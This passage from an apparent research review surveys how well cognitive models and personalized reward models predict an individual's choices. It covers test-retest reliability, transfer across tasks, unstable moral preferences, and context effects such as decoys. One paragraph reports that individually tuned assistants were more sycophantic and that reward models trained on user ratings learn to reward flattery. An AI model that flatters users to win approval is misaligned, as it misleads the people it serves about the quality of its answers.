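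Other tasks have given less impressive results. In *Using Cognitive Models to Develop Digital Twin Synthetic Known User Persona* (2023), an IBL model used a person's earlier reactions to articles to predict whether they would give the next one a thumbs up, give it a thumbs down or ignore it. Over 250 articles per person, accuracy was above 60%. Random guessing would give 33%, but always predicting the most common reaction could do much better. In *Predicting and Understanding Human Action Decisions* (Nguyen, Jamale and Gonzalez, 2024), a small general-purpose language model predicted a player's next route through a maze better than the IBL model did.

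A model could plausibly predict a person's choices between two options with 95% accuracy once the person has settled into a strategy, but it would be a mistake to expect that accuracy from an assistant that answers letters.

### Do people get the same parameters twice?

If Nadia's learning rate describes something about her, fitting the model to data from a second session two weeks later should give a similar value. Researchers measure this with test–retest reliability, which is near 1 if differences between people persist from one session to the next and near 0 if they don't. By convention, 0.7 is acceptable. Recent estimates vary widely. Most come from reinforcement-learning models, which update values much as Nadia's simple model does.

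In *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023) tested 50 healthy people twice, two weeks apart. Reliability was good for the learning rates for rewards and punishments, and fair for the parameters for how strongly people responded to those outcomes.

*Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* describes a retest of 57 people after at least ten days. Most of the measures, including the model's parameters, had reliabilities between 0.4 and 0.77. The punishment learning rate's was −0.45, so people with a high rate in one session tended to have a low one in the other. The researchers estimated these correlations by fitting both sessions in a single model, which allows for noise in each session. The correlations therefore show how stable the underlying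 differences between people are, not how well one session measures one person.

Reliability was also poor in *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, where 49 people took a reward-learning test twice. The three parameters of the best-fitting model had reliabilities of less than 0.001, 0.24 and 0.48. The third parameter's recovery test gave a correlation of 0.91, so the fitting procedure could find the right value for a simulated person, but real people's values still changed between the two tests. The reliabilities are also imprecise because there were so few participants. The 95% interval for the highest one was 0.21 to 0.67.

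Some of the change in a person's parameters between sessions comes from practice. In the first experiment of *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (2025), participants' sensitivity to rewards and punishments almost tripled between the first session and the second, three days later, then levelled off. The reward learning rate fell over the same period. A model fitted only to the first session would therefore have described how someone behaves when new to the task. In the study of young people's gambling, parameter reliabilities were between 0.11 and 0.48 across the first three sessions, which were about nine months apart, and higher across the last two, though some of the early change may have been real development at that age.

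It may seem odd that well-established psychological tasks measure individuals so poorly. Researchers often choose a task because it has nearly the same effect on everybody, and that is exactly what makes it bad at telling people apart. Reliability is roughly

variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Suppose learning rates average 0.30, with a true standard deviation of 0.05 between people, and one session measures each person's rate with a standard error of 0.10. Reliability is then 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.01), or 0.2. With 400 participants, however, the average learning rate has a standard error below 0.006. A study of this size can establish that people learn and can detect quite small differences between groups, but it provides very little information about who learns faster than whom. The anxiety study was in this position. It acknowledged its low reliability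 and relied on a sample of 427 to detect group effects.

More choices per person reduce the error. In this example, reliability rises to 0.5 with four times as many choices, but reaching 0.7 takes more than nine times as many. But people get bored or change strategy in long sessions.

Predictions can be good even when reliability is low. If people's learning rates are nearly the same, a model that uses the average rate for everyone will predict Nadia almost as well as one fitted to her, and the modeller should use the average. Low reliability becomes a problem when an assistant treats the fitted number as a fact about her, for example by showing her fewer delay warnings because the number suggests she overreacts. Before doing that, the assistant would need to find the same overreaction in a separate stretch of her record.

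## Testing the model on new tasks and at later dates

Sooner or later Nadia will ask her assistant about dentists, flats and presents for her mother, but a record of her commute contains nothing about any of them. Accurate predictions of her held-out commutes show only that the model can predict commutes from the same period. Developers can run four tests to find out how far beyond that the assistant can rely on the model.

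| Test | Example for a model fitted to Nadia's commute | What passing would justify |
|---|---|---|
| New items | Two routes she has never taken, described by time, fare and changes | Using the model for unfamiliar options in the same task |
| New tasks of the same kind | Booking a coach for a holiday | Starting from the fitted model in a related task and correcting it as she makes choices |
| New kinds of task | Splitting a restaurant bill | Treating the model as a description of Nadia, not just of how she commutes |
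| Later dates | Her commute next spring | Leaving the model alone for about as long as the gap in the test |

A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, it might correctly predict how someone splits bills this month but not how they will commute in a year.

### New items

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) reports the first test, which used ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. The model summarised 10 to 20 of a person's judgments as four numbers, then combined these with a description of each item to predict the person's other judgments. It had not been trained on data from anyone in the test.

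The gains for faces were small. After 20 attractiveness ratings, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.622, compared with 0.590 for predicting the average rating. For faces that the model had not seen and that were not in the rater's record, adding the rater's own ratings raised the correlation from 0.416 to 0.441.

People differed more about art. With 100 ratings per person, the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.55 when the model used different weights for each person on the same qualities, and to 0.575 when it also allowed for reversed preferences. Many of the differences were over whether people preferred abstract or figurative art, and 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the majority. But when 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, individual weights raised the correlation by only 0.03. So a developer who tests a model on one group of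 users can't assume it will do as well on another.

The same students also rated fashion and landscapes. Students whose taste was close to the crowd's in one domain tended to have taste close to the crowd's in the others, although the correlations were weak. Reversed preferences did not carry over from one domain to another. If Nadia prefers paintings that most people dislike, that is no reason for her assistant to recommend unpopular beaches.

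### The same person on several tasks

Most large collections of psychological data record each person on only one task. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a new dataset, Cross-Psych-101. Its public version has 261,551 decisions by 591 people, and the experiments also used data from ten more people who did not want their data released.

The dataset has 12 tasks in four categories. In bandit tasks, people learn which options pay best by trying them. In trade-off tasks, they make choices involving risk or delay, such as choosing between two lotteries. Structure tasks include classifying shapes and estimating quantities, and social tasks include splitting money with a stranger. Each person was randomly assigned two categories and did all three tasks in each.

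The researchers first trained a language model on single-task experiments to make their own version of Centaur, an earlier model of human choices. They then trained it on these data to make Cross-Centaur. Cross-Centaur receives a description of one task, a person's choices in it and a description of a target task. It then predicts that person's choices in the target task one by one. The researchers kept the data from about a fifth of the participants for testing.

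They then checked whether it mattered whose history the model received. For trade-off tasks, the average negative log-likelihood was 0.790 with the person's own history, 0.858 with a stranger's and 0.889 with none. To turn an error into a probability, raise e to the power of minus the error. The model typically gave a probability of 45.4% to what the person did when it had their own history, 42.4% when it had a stranger's and 41.1% when it had none. (These are geometric means, so a few very confident mistakes can lower them a lot.)

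Each of these errors is itself an average over three situations, which look quite different when separated.

| Where the history came from | Person's own | A stranger's | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same trade-off task | 40.3% | 35.3% | 33.4% |
| Another trade-off task | 44.8% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| A task in another category | 51.9% | 51.8% | 51.8% |

Results differ between rows even when the model has no history, so the rows must contain different mixes of choices. This means only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The person's own history helped when it came from the same task or another trade-off task, but added almost nothing when it came from another category.

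The other three categories show a similar pattern. When the history came from another category, using the person's own choices instead of a stranger's reduced the error by 0.002 for bandit tasks and 0.005 for social tasks, and did not reduce it for structure tasks. For bandit tasks, the model did slightly better with no history than with the person's own history. Asano and colleagues conclude that behaviour in one domain helps to predict behaviour in another. Their results support this for related tasks, but hardly at all for different kinds of task.

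Even the gains on related tasks may be overstated. Cross-Centaur always had the right person's history in training, so testing it with a stranger's history or none at all could make its predictions worse. A model trained without histories would be a fairer comparison.

The experiment may understate how much a person's history can help, though, because Cross-Centaur also receives the person's earlier choices in the target task. By the tenth lottery, the first nine choices already show how cautious the person is, so the history adds less. When Nadia first asks for help choosing a dentist, her assistant has no earlier choices of dentist to go on. Her history might matter more then, but averages over whole tasks can't show whether it does.

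The researchers also removed whole tasks from training, so the training data included nobody's choices in the target task. Cross-Centaur did better than Centaur on nine of the 12 unseen tasks and worse on three: one-off gambles, picking the odd one out of three pictures, and choosing how to divide money with a stranger. On seven of the nine improved tasks, the error fell by less than 0.01, which raises the typical probability given to people's actual choices by less than 1%. The largest improvement, from 1.830 to 1.777, was on the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split of 100 points and the other can refuse it. Because Centaur was trained differently, some of these gains may come from learning more about people in general.

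### Whether the fitted numbers carry over

A cognitive model might do better, because its parameters are supposed to describe the person. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 291 people aged 8 to 30, who each did three learning tasks in one session. In the first, they learned which flower each butterfly preferred, with feedback that was sometimes misleading. In the second, they looked for a coin in one of two boxes, and the correct box switched without warning. In the third, they learned which button went with each picture, with reliable feedback but up to five pictures to remember.

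The average learning rate for rewards was 0.22 for the butterflies, 0.77 for the boxes and 0.07 for the pictures. Learning rates differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task. In the simple model of Nadia, a learning rate of 0.77 gives her an 86% chance of taking the train after the late bus, while a rate of 0.07 gives her 43%. A developer who measured her learning rate with one of these games and copied it into a model of her commute could get either prediction.

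A parameter could still be useful if people kept roughly the same rank across tasks, so that fast learners in one were also fast learners in the next. Eckstein and colleagues found some evidence of this. After they allowed for age, people who chose more randomly with the butterflies also tended to do so in the other two tasks, and the reward learning rate showed a similar pattern. The links were weak, though. Even for the strongest, randomness with the butterflies and the boxes, someone one standard deviation above average in one task would be expected to be only 0.28 standard deviations above average in the other. Neither parameter carried over between the boxes and the pictures, the two least similar tasks. Forgetting did not carry over between any of the tasks, and people who learned quickly from bad outcomes with the boxes tended, if anything, to learn slowly from them with the pictures.

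To check whether imprecise fitting explained the low correlations between tasks, the researchers simulated people with the same parameters in every task and estimated those parameters as they had for real people. The simulated people's estimates did correlate between tasks, and most of the correlations for real people were significantly lower.

One explanation is that people adjust to the task. In the picture task, a bad outcome always meant a wrong answer, so it was best to learn from it quickly. In the box task, the correct choice also failed a quarter of the time, so it was better to learn more slowly. A sensible person should therefore have different learning rates in the two tasks, and a model that gives them one fixed rate will be wrong about at least one task.

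Researchers can try to learn how behaviour in one setting translates into behaviour in another, instead of copying a model's parameter values across. In *Predicting human decision-making across task conditions via individuality transfer* (Higashi, 2026), one neural network summarises how a person behaved in one condition of a task, and another uses the summary to build a predictor for a different condition. The method worked on a value-based task and a perceptual one. But the study tested transfer between versions of the same task, which is much easier than predicting someone's choices about dentists from their choices about commuting.

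Some parameters may also transfer better than others. *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* describes a learning exercise that takes under 15 minutes and uses ACT-R's memory equations to measure how fast a person forgets, and reports that the result extrapolates reliably. The exercise could give an IBL model of Ana a personal decay rate in place of the default of 0.5. Developers would still have to check that she forgets bike rides at the same rate as study material.

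### What changes from week to week

Poor test–retest reliability can mean that a measurement is noisy or that the person has changed. In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these by giving 90 people seven tasks every week for 12 weeks, along with a survey about their mood and daily activities. They then divided the change in each parameter over time into effects of practice, effects of mood and unexplained noise.

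Practice affected nearly all the parameters. People became more consistent and slightly more patient when choosing between a small sum now and a larger one later, and more willing to take risks when choosing between lotteries. Neither task has right answers, so a developer could easily mistake these effects of repetition for changes in what people value. The changes were largest at the start and shrank with each session, which suggests refitting the model more often while a task is new to someone. If Nadia has just moved to the city, a model fitted to her first month of commuting may predict her choices in the sixth month poorly.

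Mood had smaller and less consistent effects. When people felt better, they chose more randomly between sooner and later payments but made fewer random responses in a task about when to press a key, so no single correction for mood would work for both tasks. For most parameters, much of the variation remained unexplained.

### Unstable moral choices

When someone gives different answers to the same moral question, it is harder to decide which one an assistant should follow. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had participants choose between the same six pairs of kidney patients throughout the ten sessions that later supplied data for the two-stage model. In their larger study, participants chose their usual patient more than 99% of the time when one patient was the obvious choice, but 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. Even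 a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would therefore be wrong about one time in eight on those three pairs.

Rushing does not seem to explain the changes. On the controversial pairs, people took longer to give their unusual answers than their usual ones (13.7 seconds versus 9.1 in one case). Their answers were also less stable when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that many of these decisions were close.

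Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a new model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs. When the researchers did the same with a simulated person who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models agreed on about 88%. Fitting a model to some 60 choices thus produced about 12 points of disagreement without any change in the person, which leaves about 8 of the 20 points to be explained by real people's inconsistency. Even 8 points may be too high, because the simulated person checked features in a strict order, and a more complicated rule could be harder to recover from so few choices.

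Models of different people agreed on about 74% of pairs, so people seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. However, the comparison is biased against self-agreement because the researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, so they had less fitting error than the single-session models.

### Telling a change of mind from noise

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people over three to five sessions spanning up to two weeks. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers grouped participants by how stable their answers were and how well the models from their different sessions agreed.

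The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have been working out what mattered to them or getting tired. An assistant should follow their later choices if they were working out what mattered and their earlier ones if they were getting tired, but the choices look the same in both cases.

Another 55 people often changed their answers although their fitted models stayed much the same. They tended to weigh many features, so small fluctuations could easily have changed their answers. For the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, the weights changed a lot, partly because of how the researchers formed the groups. The error rate of one common type of preference model was 16 percentage points higher for these people than for the stable group.

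The timing of a model's errors helps to separate careless answers from changing preferences. A model of someone with fixed preferences who sometimes answers carelessly should be about as accurate next week as it is today, but if the person's preferences are changing, the model should get worse. For the group that was unstable on both measures, models fitted to a single session got worse over later questions, significantly for three of the four sessions tested. This suggests some real change, but either boredom with hundreds of questions about kidneys or a change in moral view could have caused it.

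Keswani and colleagues argue that each cause needs a different remedy. If a person has changed their mind, developers can give recent choices more weight. If the person was distracted, developers can fit the model with a method that tolerates random errors. If the person is still forming a view, the assistant should keep asking. Developers often can't tell from choices alone which of these applies, so the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons too.

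*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that a person's first few moral choices may be inconsistent with one another. If an assistant fits a model to five answers and uses that model to choose all the later questions, it could spend the rest of the session refining the wrong one.

### When to refit

A developer can set a threshold in advance for when to refit the model, to avoid both fitting noise and letting the model go out of date. Suppose a model has been right about 85% of Nadia's choices. If nothing has changed, it should get about 34 of the next 40 right. It will get 30 or fewer about 7% of the time by chance, so a developer who checked 40 new choices every month and refitted at 30 or fewer would have at least one false alarm in most years. It will get 28 or fewer only about 1% of the time, so 28 is a better threshold, although the developer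 would miss smaller changes.

A low score is a reason to investigate before replacing the model. The assistant can repeat a few old questions, including some that used to be easy for Nadia. If only her answers to close calls have changed, noise is the more likely explanation. If she now answers an easy question differently, something has probably happened, and the assistant should ask her what. She may have a new job across town, so that the old record describes a commute she no longer makes. If she says she has just had a terrible week, the developer should keep the old model.

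If the developer refits, the new model will differ from the old one even if Nadia hasn't changed. To see how much difference to expect, the developer can use the old model to simulate a new record of the same length, fit a model to it, and repeat this many times. If the new model differs from the old one by no more than the models fitted to simulated records do, there is only weak evidence that Nadia has changed, and it may be better to fit one model to both records.

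### Where an assistant can rely on the model

The evidence supports a narrow rule. An assistant can act on the model's prediction without asking when all of these hold:

- The person has made this kind of decision before, and the model beat the simple baselines on held-out examples of it.
- The options fall within the range of those examples. A record of journeys under an hour says little about a nine-hour one.
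- The model has passed a recent check, and the time since then is no longer than a gap over which it has already held up.
- The decision is not a close call on which the person's own answers vary.

For a new but related task, the assistant can use the model's prediction as a first guess, tell the person it is guessing, and learn from any correction. If Nadia has always paid more to avoid changing trains, it can list the direct coach first and let her choose. For a new kind of task, the Cross-Centaur results give the assistant little reason to use her history. It should ask her what she prefers, or offer what suits most people and tell her so.

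When a person is torn between two options, what the assistant should do depends on who bears the consequences. If Nadia can't decide between two sandwiches, the assistant can pick either. But when a doctor is torn between two patients, the choice still matters to the patients, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, so the assistant should return the decision to the doctor and show how the doctor has answered similar cases before.

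People should also be able to change these limits. In a survey on human-like reasoning by Keswani and colleagues, more than half of participants rated ways to adjust an AI's reasoning as essential or very desirable for self-driving cars and kidney allocation. A simple way to offer this would be to show Nadia a list of the decisions the assistant makes without asking. She could then remove train tickets from the list after one bad booking.

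## Comparing it with learned preference models

A reward model trained on many people's comparisons lets an assistant fall back on what suits most people when it has no useful record of a person's choices. It can also score things no cognitive model covers, such as a draft email or an explanation of a tenancy agreement. Developers who want an assistant to suit one user therefore usually start with a reward model and adjust it.

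### How developers adjust a reward model to one user

A reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a score, and developers train it with the Bradley–Terry formula. To personalise it, they have to make the score depend on the user as well.

The simplest way to personalize a preference model is to include the user's past comparisons in its input, in the hope that it can infer the user's preferences from them. Another is to represent each user with a vector, a short list of numbers. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes a version called variational preference learning, in which one network compresses a user's comparisons into the vector and another uses the vector to score new answers.

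Many recent methods instead treat each user as a mixture of shared reward functions:

score for a user = λ₁ × φ₁(answer) + λ₂ × φ₂(answer) + …

The functions φ are the same for everyone, and only the weights λ vary from user to user. Suppose φ₁ rewards brevity and φ₂ rewards warmth. A short, blunt email to Nadia's landlord scores 0.9 on φ₁ and 0.2 on φ₂, and a long, friendly one scores 0.3 and 0.9. If Nadia's weights are 2 and 0.5, the blunt email totals 1.90 and the friendly one 1.05, so she has a 70% chance of preferring the blunt one. For a user with the weights reversed, the chance is 25%. Real systems learn the functions from data, so the functions don't come labeled as "brevity" or "warmth".

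The model has to estimate only a few weights for a new user, so a few new labels may be enough. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports adapting to an unknown user with a few dozen ranked pairs. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses 10 to 20. Its system picks the question whose answer is most uncertain given the user's answers so far. In tests with simulated answers, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

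They also tried the method on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons to set the weights, then 15 more between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalised version of it. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. The test did not compare it with an answer personalised to somebody else, so some of the gain could come from changes that most people would like.

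### How much the personal part adds

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on real people whose data was not used in training. Their own method mixes two shared reward functions, using weights adjusted for each user. It learns starting weights from which one small adjustment gives the best predictions, instead of starting each new user at the average weights. Training gives extra emphasis to users who are hard to predict.

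The tests used two datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, and each new user supplied about three conversations for the adjustment. The other contains comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons from each new user. The table gives accuracy on new users' remaining choices.

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One Bradley–Terry reward model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% |
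| User vector (variational preference learning) | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| Mixture of shared functions (LoRe) | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Written description of the user (SynthesizeMe) | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Mixture with learned starting weights | 65.2% | 69.6% |

The best method, from Cai and colleagues, beat the unpersonalised model by 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points. Part of that lead came from a newer reward model. With the older one that most of its rivals used, the method scored 64.9% and 69.0%. The method was right only 38% of the time for the tenth of new PRISM users it predicted worst, although its accuracy will always be low for some users by chance when each has few test choices.

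More elaborate models have not scored far above this range. *P-GenRM* (2026), whose model writes its own scoring scheme for each user, reports 65.2% accuracy with every user group weighted equally. Increasing model size does not solve the problem either. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three topic areas.

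In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal part, then deleted the personal part to measure its contribution. On data from 200 people, with a median of 225 comparisons each, their model raised accuracy from 64% to 67%. Deleting the personal parts made no detectable difference, even for people with 250 comparisons or more. For 60 new users, learning a personal part from five comparisons lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points, and learning it from 50 did not help. They found the same null result on the PRISM dataset.

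A method that can't detect personal preferences would also produce this result, so Eldagla and colleagues checked for this by adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong personal preferences of that kind, but people may have weaker ones, or ones that a weighted sum of the network's features can't express. Eldagla and colleagues also report that a data-processing bug affected the higher accuracies originally published for LoRe.

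People notice only a small benefit when an assistant is tuned to them individually. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to talk to four assistants without knowing which was which. The individually tuned assistant gave the favourite first answer in 31.8% of trials, compared with 28.5% for one tuned on everyone's pooled preferences and 22.0% for the generic model. A model given a written description of the user won only 17.7%, mostly because its answers were shorter. Changing tastes are probably not the main reason the gain from individual tuning was small, since 92% of participants agreed that their preference statements from two years earlier still described them.

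Both tuned assistants were also more sycophantic than the others, and participants rated sycophantic conversations higher. A reward model trained to predict such ratings will learn to reward flattery, whether or not the user would endorse it.

Results on simulated users look better. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 61% to 75% on new choices, but the "users" in its three benchmarks follow artificial rules, such as valuing one dimension of quality. Its more useful finding is that models given a user's past comparisons as input use the text of those comparisons but mostly not the labels showing which answer the user preferred. When the researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, reversing each user's preferences, the models still made the same prediction in 86% of the cases they had previously got right.

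Wang and colleagues instead make a small change to the network's weights for each past comparison, towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. Reversing the labels reverses the change, and doing so flipped 78% of the correct predictions.

### What a cognitive model offers in exchange

These results leave room for improvement, but some of the error can't be removed. When Kirk and colleagues compared participants' ratings of four conversations with their rankings of the same four, the top-rated conversation was also ranked first only 69% of the time. According to *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), even trained annotators agree only moderately about which personalised answers are good.

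A cognitive model might do better with little data, because its theory rules out most of the patterns that a flexible network could learn. It can represent a person's errors separately from their values, and its parameters have meanings that a person can check. But somebody has to choose its features by hand, as in Ana's model, whereas a reward model turns an email into thousands of numbers without anyone choosing them.

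Models with built-in structure do better when there is little data per person, but the evidence doesn't show that the structure has to be cognitive. A model that treats each user as a mixture of shared reward functions also needs few answers from a new user, because it has already learned the functions from other people's data. In the kidney study, ordinary logistic regression came within about a point of the psychologically motivated model. A better test of cognitive structure would keep the features the same and change only the theory of how people choose.

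### How an extra option changes a choice

De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*. They kept the usual weighted sum of features as the measure of what a person values, but replaced the Bradley–Terry rule with an approximation of a cognitive model of choice. They wanted to capture context effects, in which the other options on offer change how people choose between two things.

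In their made-up example, people choose between a trip to Paris and a trip to London, both with free coffee, and 70% choose Paris while 30% choose London. A third option is then added, the same London trip without the coffee. Hardly anyone should want it, but adding it raises the share of people who choose London with coffee to 40%. This is called an attraction effect, and the inferior London trip is the decoy.

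The Bradley–Terry rule can't produce this pattern. With three or more options, it makes each one's probability proportional to the exponential of its score, so adding an option lowers the other probabilities without changing the ratio between them. Suppose 2% of people choose London without coffee. The rule then predicts 68.6% for Paris and 29.4% for London with coffee, which keeps the ratio at 7 to 3, but the actual figures are 58% and 40%. A modeller who fits the rule to the new choices will find that Paris's lead in score has shrunk from 0.85 to 0.37, and may conclude that people now like London more.

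Different context effects can need different explanations. In the compromise effect, a middling option becomes more popular when it sits between two extremes, such as a mid-priced hotel between a cheap, poor one and an expensive, excellent one. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that a simple rule based on ranking options by each attribute can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect. If the rule gives each hotel 3, 2 or 1 points for its rank on price and on quality, then takes a weighted average, the middle hotel always scores 2. The two extremes' scores also average 2, so at least one of them always scores at least as high as the middle hotel.

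### Making the cognitive model fast enough to fit

The theory behind the hybrid, developed by Andrew Howes and colleagues in 2016, assumes that people have stable values but can't judge options precisely. They form a rough impression of how good each option is overall, and also compare the options feature by feature, judging each as better, worse or about the same. Both kinds of judgement can be wrong. If the comparison error is 0.3, for example, 30% of the comparisons are random guesses among the three answers. A third of those guesses are right, so the person compares correctly 80% of the time.

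The person then chooses the option with the highest expected value, given these impressions. London with coffee matches or beats another option on every feature, which is some evidence that it is good. The menu offers no such evidence for Paris. The decoy therefore changes the choice without changing what the person values.

Calculating the probability of a choice under this theory is slow. An outside observer can't see the person's impressions, so the calculation has to average over all the impressions the person might have had, and for each of these over all the options that could have caused it. Fitting the model means repeating this for many possible values of the person's weights and errors. De Peuter and colleagues train two neural networks to do most of the work in advance:

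1. They simulate many people choosing from many menus. For each one, they draw random weights and error rates, calculate the true value of every option, and generate noisy impressions.
2. The first network learns to estimate the true values from the impressions. Training penalises its squared error, so the best it can do is give the average true value for those impressions, which is the expected value the theory requires.
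3. Each simulated person chooses the option with the highest estimate. The second network learns to predict these choices from the menu, the weights and the error rates, without seeing the impressions.
4. To fit a real person, the researchers search for the weights and error rates with which the second network gives the highest probability to that person's choices.

In a test with gambles, the first network ranked three options in the same order as the slower calculation 92% of the time.

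The researchers also made a combined version that draws on the linear context logit, a statistical model in which a person's weights shift with the average features of the available options. For instance, if every hotel on the list is expensive, the weight on review scores might rise. The model learns these shifts from data but doesn't explain why they happen.

### Results on human choices

De Peuter and colleagues used four sets of human choices: among three hotels described by price and rating, between two voting districts judged on compactness, among six alternative-fuel cars with 21 features each, and among three rental properties. The table shows how much each model reduced the negative log-likelihood on held-out choices, compared with the Bradley–Terry model.

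| Choices | Linear context logit | Cognitive approximation | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Voting districts | 3.7% | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Cars | 1.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Rental properties | 2.9% | 3.1% | 4.4% |

The combined version did best or joint best on three of the four. The purely statistical model did best on the cars, where the researchers suspect they had too few example menus to train the first network well. Much of the improvement over Bradley–Terry doesn't require any cognitive theory, since the linear context logit achieved about two-thirds of the combined version's gain on the rental properties.

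Only the rental data had enough choices per person, between 530 and 1,060, to fit a model to each individual. To test the models with fewer choices, the researchers let each one pick 25 questions from each of 75 participants' records and predict the rest. Both cognitive versions predicted better than all their rivals at every step after the start, and their lead over the linear context logit was clearer than with the full data. This is good evidence that the theory reduces the amount of data needed, at least on this task. However, the advantage would probably be smaller on everyday menus, because the experimenters who collected the choices had designed the menus to span the whole range of context effects.

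The difference was larger for inferred values than for predictions. Small groups of people had separately ranked six sets of voting districts by compactness, and the researchers checked whether the values inferred from the two-way choices gave the same order. They scored agreement on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Bradley–Terry scored 0.16, the linear context logit 0.29, the cognitive approximation 0.62 and the combined version 0.53. Ignoring ties, 0.62 means 81% of pairs were in the same order as in the people's rankings, and 0.16 means 58%.

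The cognitive approximation predicted these choices less well than the linear context logit but recovered the values much better. A developer who selected a model by its predictions alone would have picked the wrong one for an adviser. However, there were only six sets of rankings, and the values inferred with the cognitive versions matched them well only when the researchers included prior assumptions about plausible error rates.

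De Peuter and colleagues also applied the model to designing car crash structures, drainage networks and chemical syntheses. In the first two, it gave good recommendations after about ten questions. But the designers were simulated with the same model, so these were in effect parameter-recovery tests.

### What has followed

The hybrid handles only menus of a fixed size. It could score a language model's answers if someone supplied features for them, but it would not model how people read and interpret text. De Peuter and colleagues proposed adding this as a next step, but more recent papers have pursued narrower goals.

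*DeepHalo* (2026) introduces a neural network that learns context effects from data and lets the modeller limit how many options can interact. When options have no described features, it can in principle represent any context effect, including ones no theory predicts. The hybrid's advantage over such a network should therefore be greatest when data are scarce.

Others have added one human limitation at a time to the Bradley–Terry formula. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) adds limited attention. Suppose a robot asks a user which of two ways of carrying a coffee is better. Route A stays farther from a laptop, which is worth 2 points to the user, and route B stays farther from a person, which is worth 1. The ordinary formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. But if the user is looking only at the distance from the person, B has the 73% chance, and a robot using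 the ordinary formula would wrongly take a choice of B as a sign that the laptop hardly matters.

Merker and colleagues reduce this problem by telling the user which features to look at and ignoring the others when interpreting the answer. They also direct the questions at features that the user neglected when first teaching the robot. In simulations with few questions, this targeting beat the standard method by up to 30.8%. In a study with real users, targeting the questions and telling users which features to look at each helped the robot learn what people wanted.

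*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering β, the consistency parameter, for comparisons in which bias is likely, so that they count for less. This is simpler than the hybrid, but it treats bias as noise. It would discount a choice made with a decoy present, while the hybrid can also estimate which way the decoy shifted the choice. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times instead, and proves that they can make a new person's reward parameters recoverable when choices alone do not.

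Learned models can also represent some errors explicitly. A full cognitive model adds a theory of how the errors arise. This helps only if the theory is right, because a wrong one can distort the inferred values.

### Preferences that a user can read and edit

Learned models can also have readable parts. Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to label their shared reward functions after training, with names such as "Informal vs. Formal". In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) build the model around named dimensions and let users correct it.

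The method starts with a collection of options, such as films. A language model writes reasons for choosing each film in a pair over the other, then condenses the reasons into ten dimensions, including emotional depth, action and humour. It compares films on each dimension to produce scores. A simple regression finds the direction in the films' 4,096-number embeddings that best matches each set of scores. The preference model then needs only ten weights per person.

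The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, each making 20 choices. Some participants only made choices. After each choice, the others saw three statements about what it seemed to reveal, such as that they love emotional films, and could keep each statement, remove it, or change its strength.

| What changed | Gain on dilemmas (percentage points) | Gain on films (percentage points) |
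|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| User keeps or removes statements | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| User changes the strength of statements | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The last two rows show gains over using the named dimensions alone. The edits helped most after the first few choices, and less as choices accumulated. Random dimensions are a weak baseline, so the comparison also included the ten unnamed directions along which the options varied most. The named dimensions did as well as these on films and better on dilemmas, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy.

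People's approval of a summary was a poor guide to its accuracy. Participants who kept or removed statements about films clearly preferred the resulting summary of their taste, but it predicted their choices no better. If Nadia reads her profile and says "yes, that's me", her assistant still needs to test it on her next choices.

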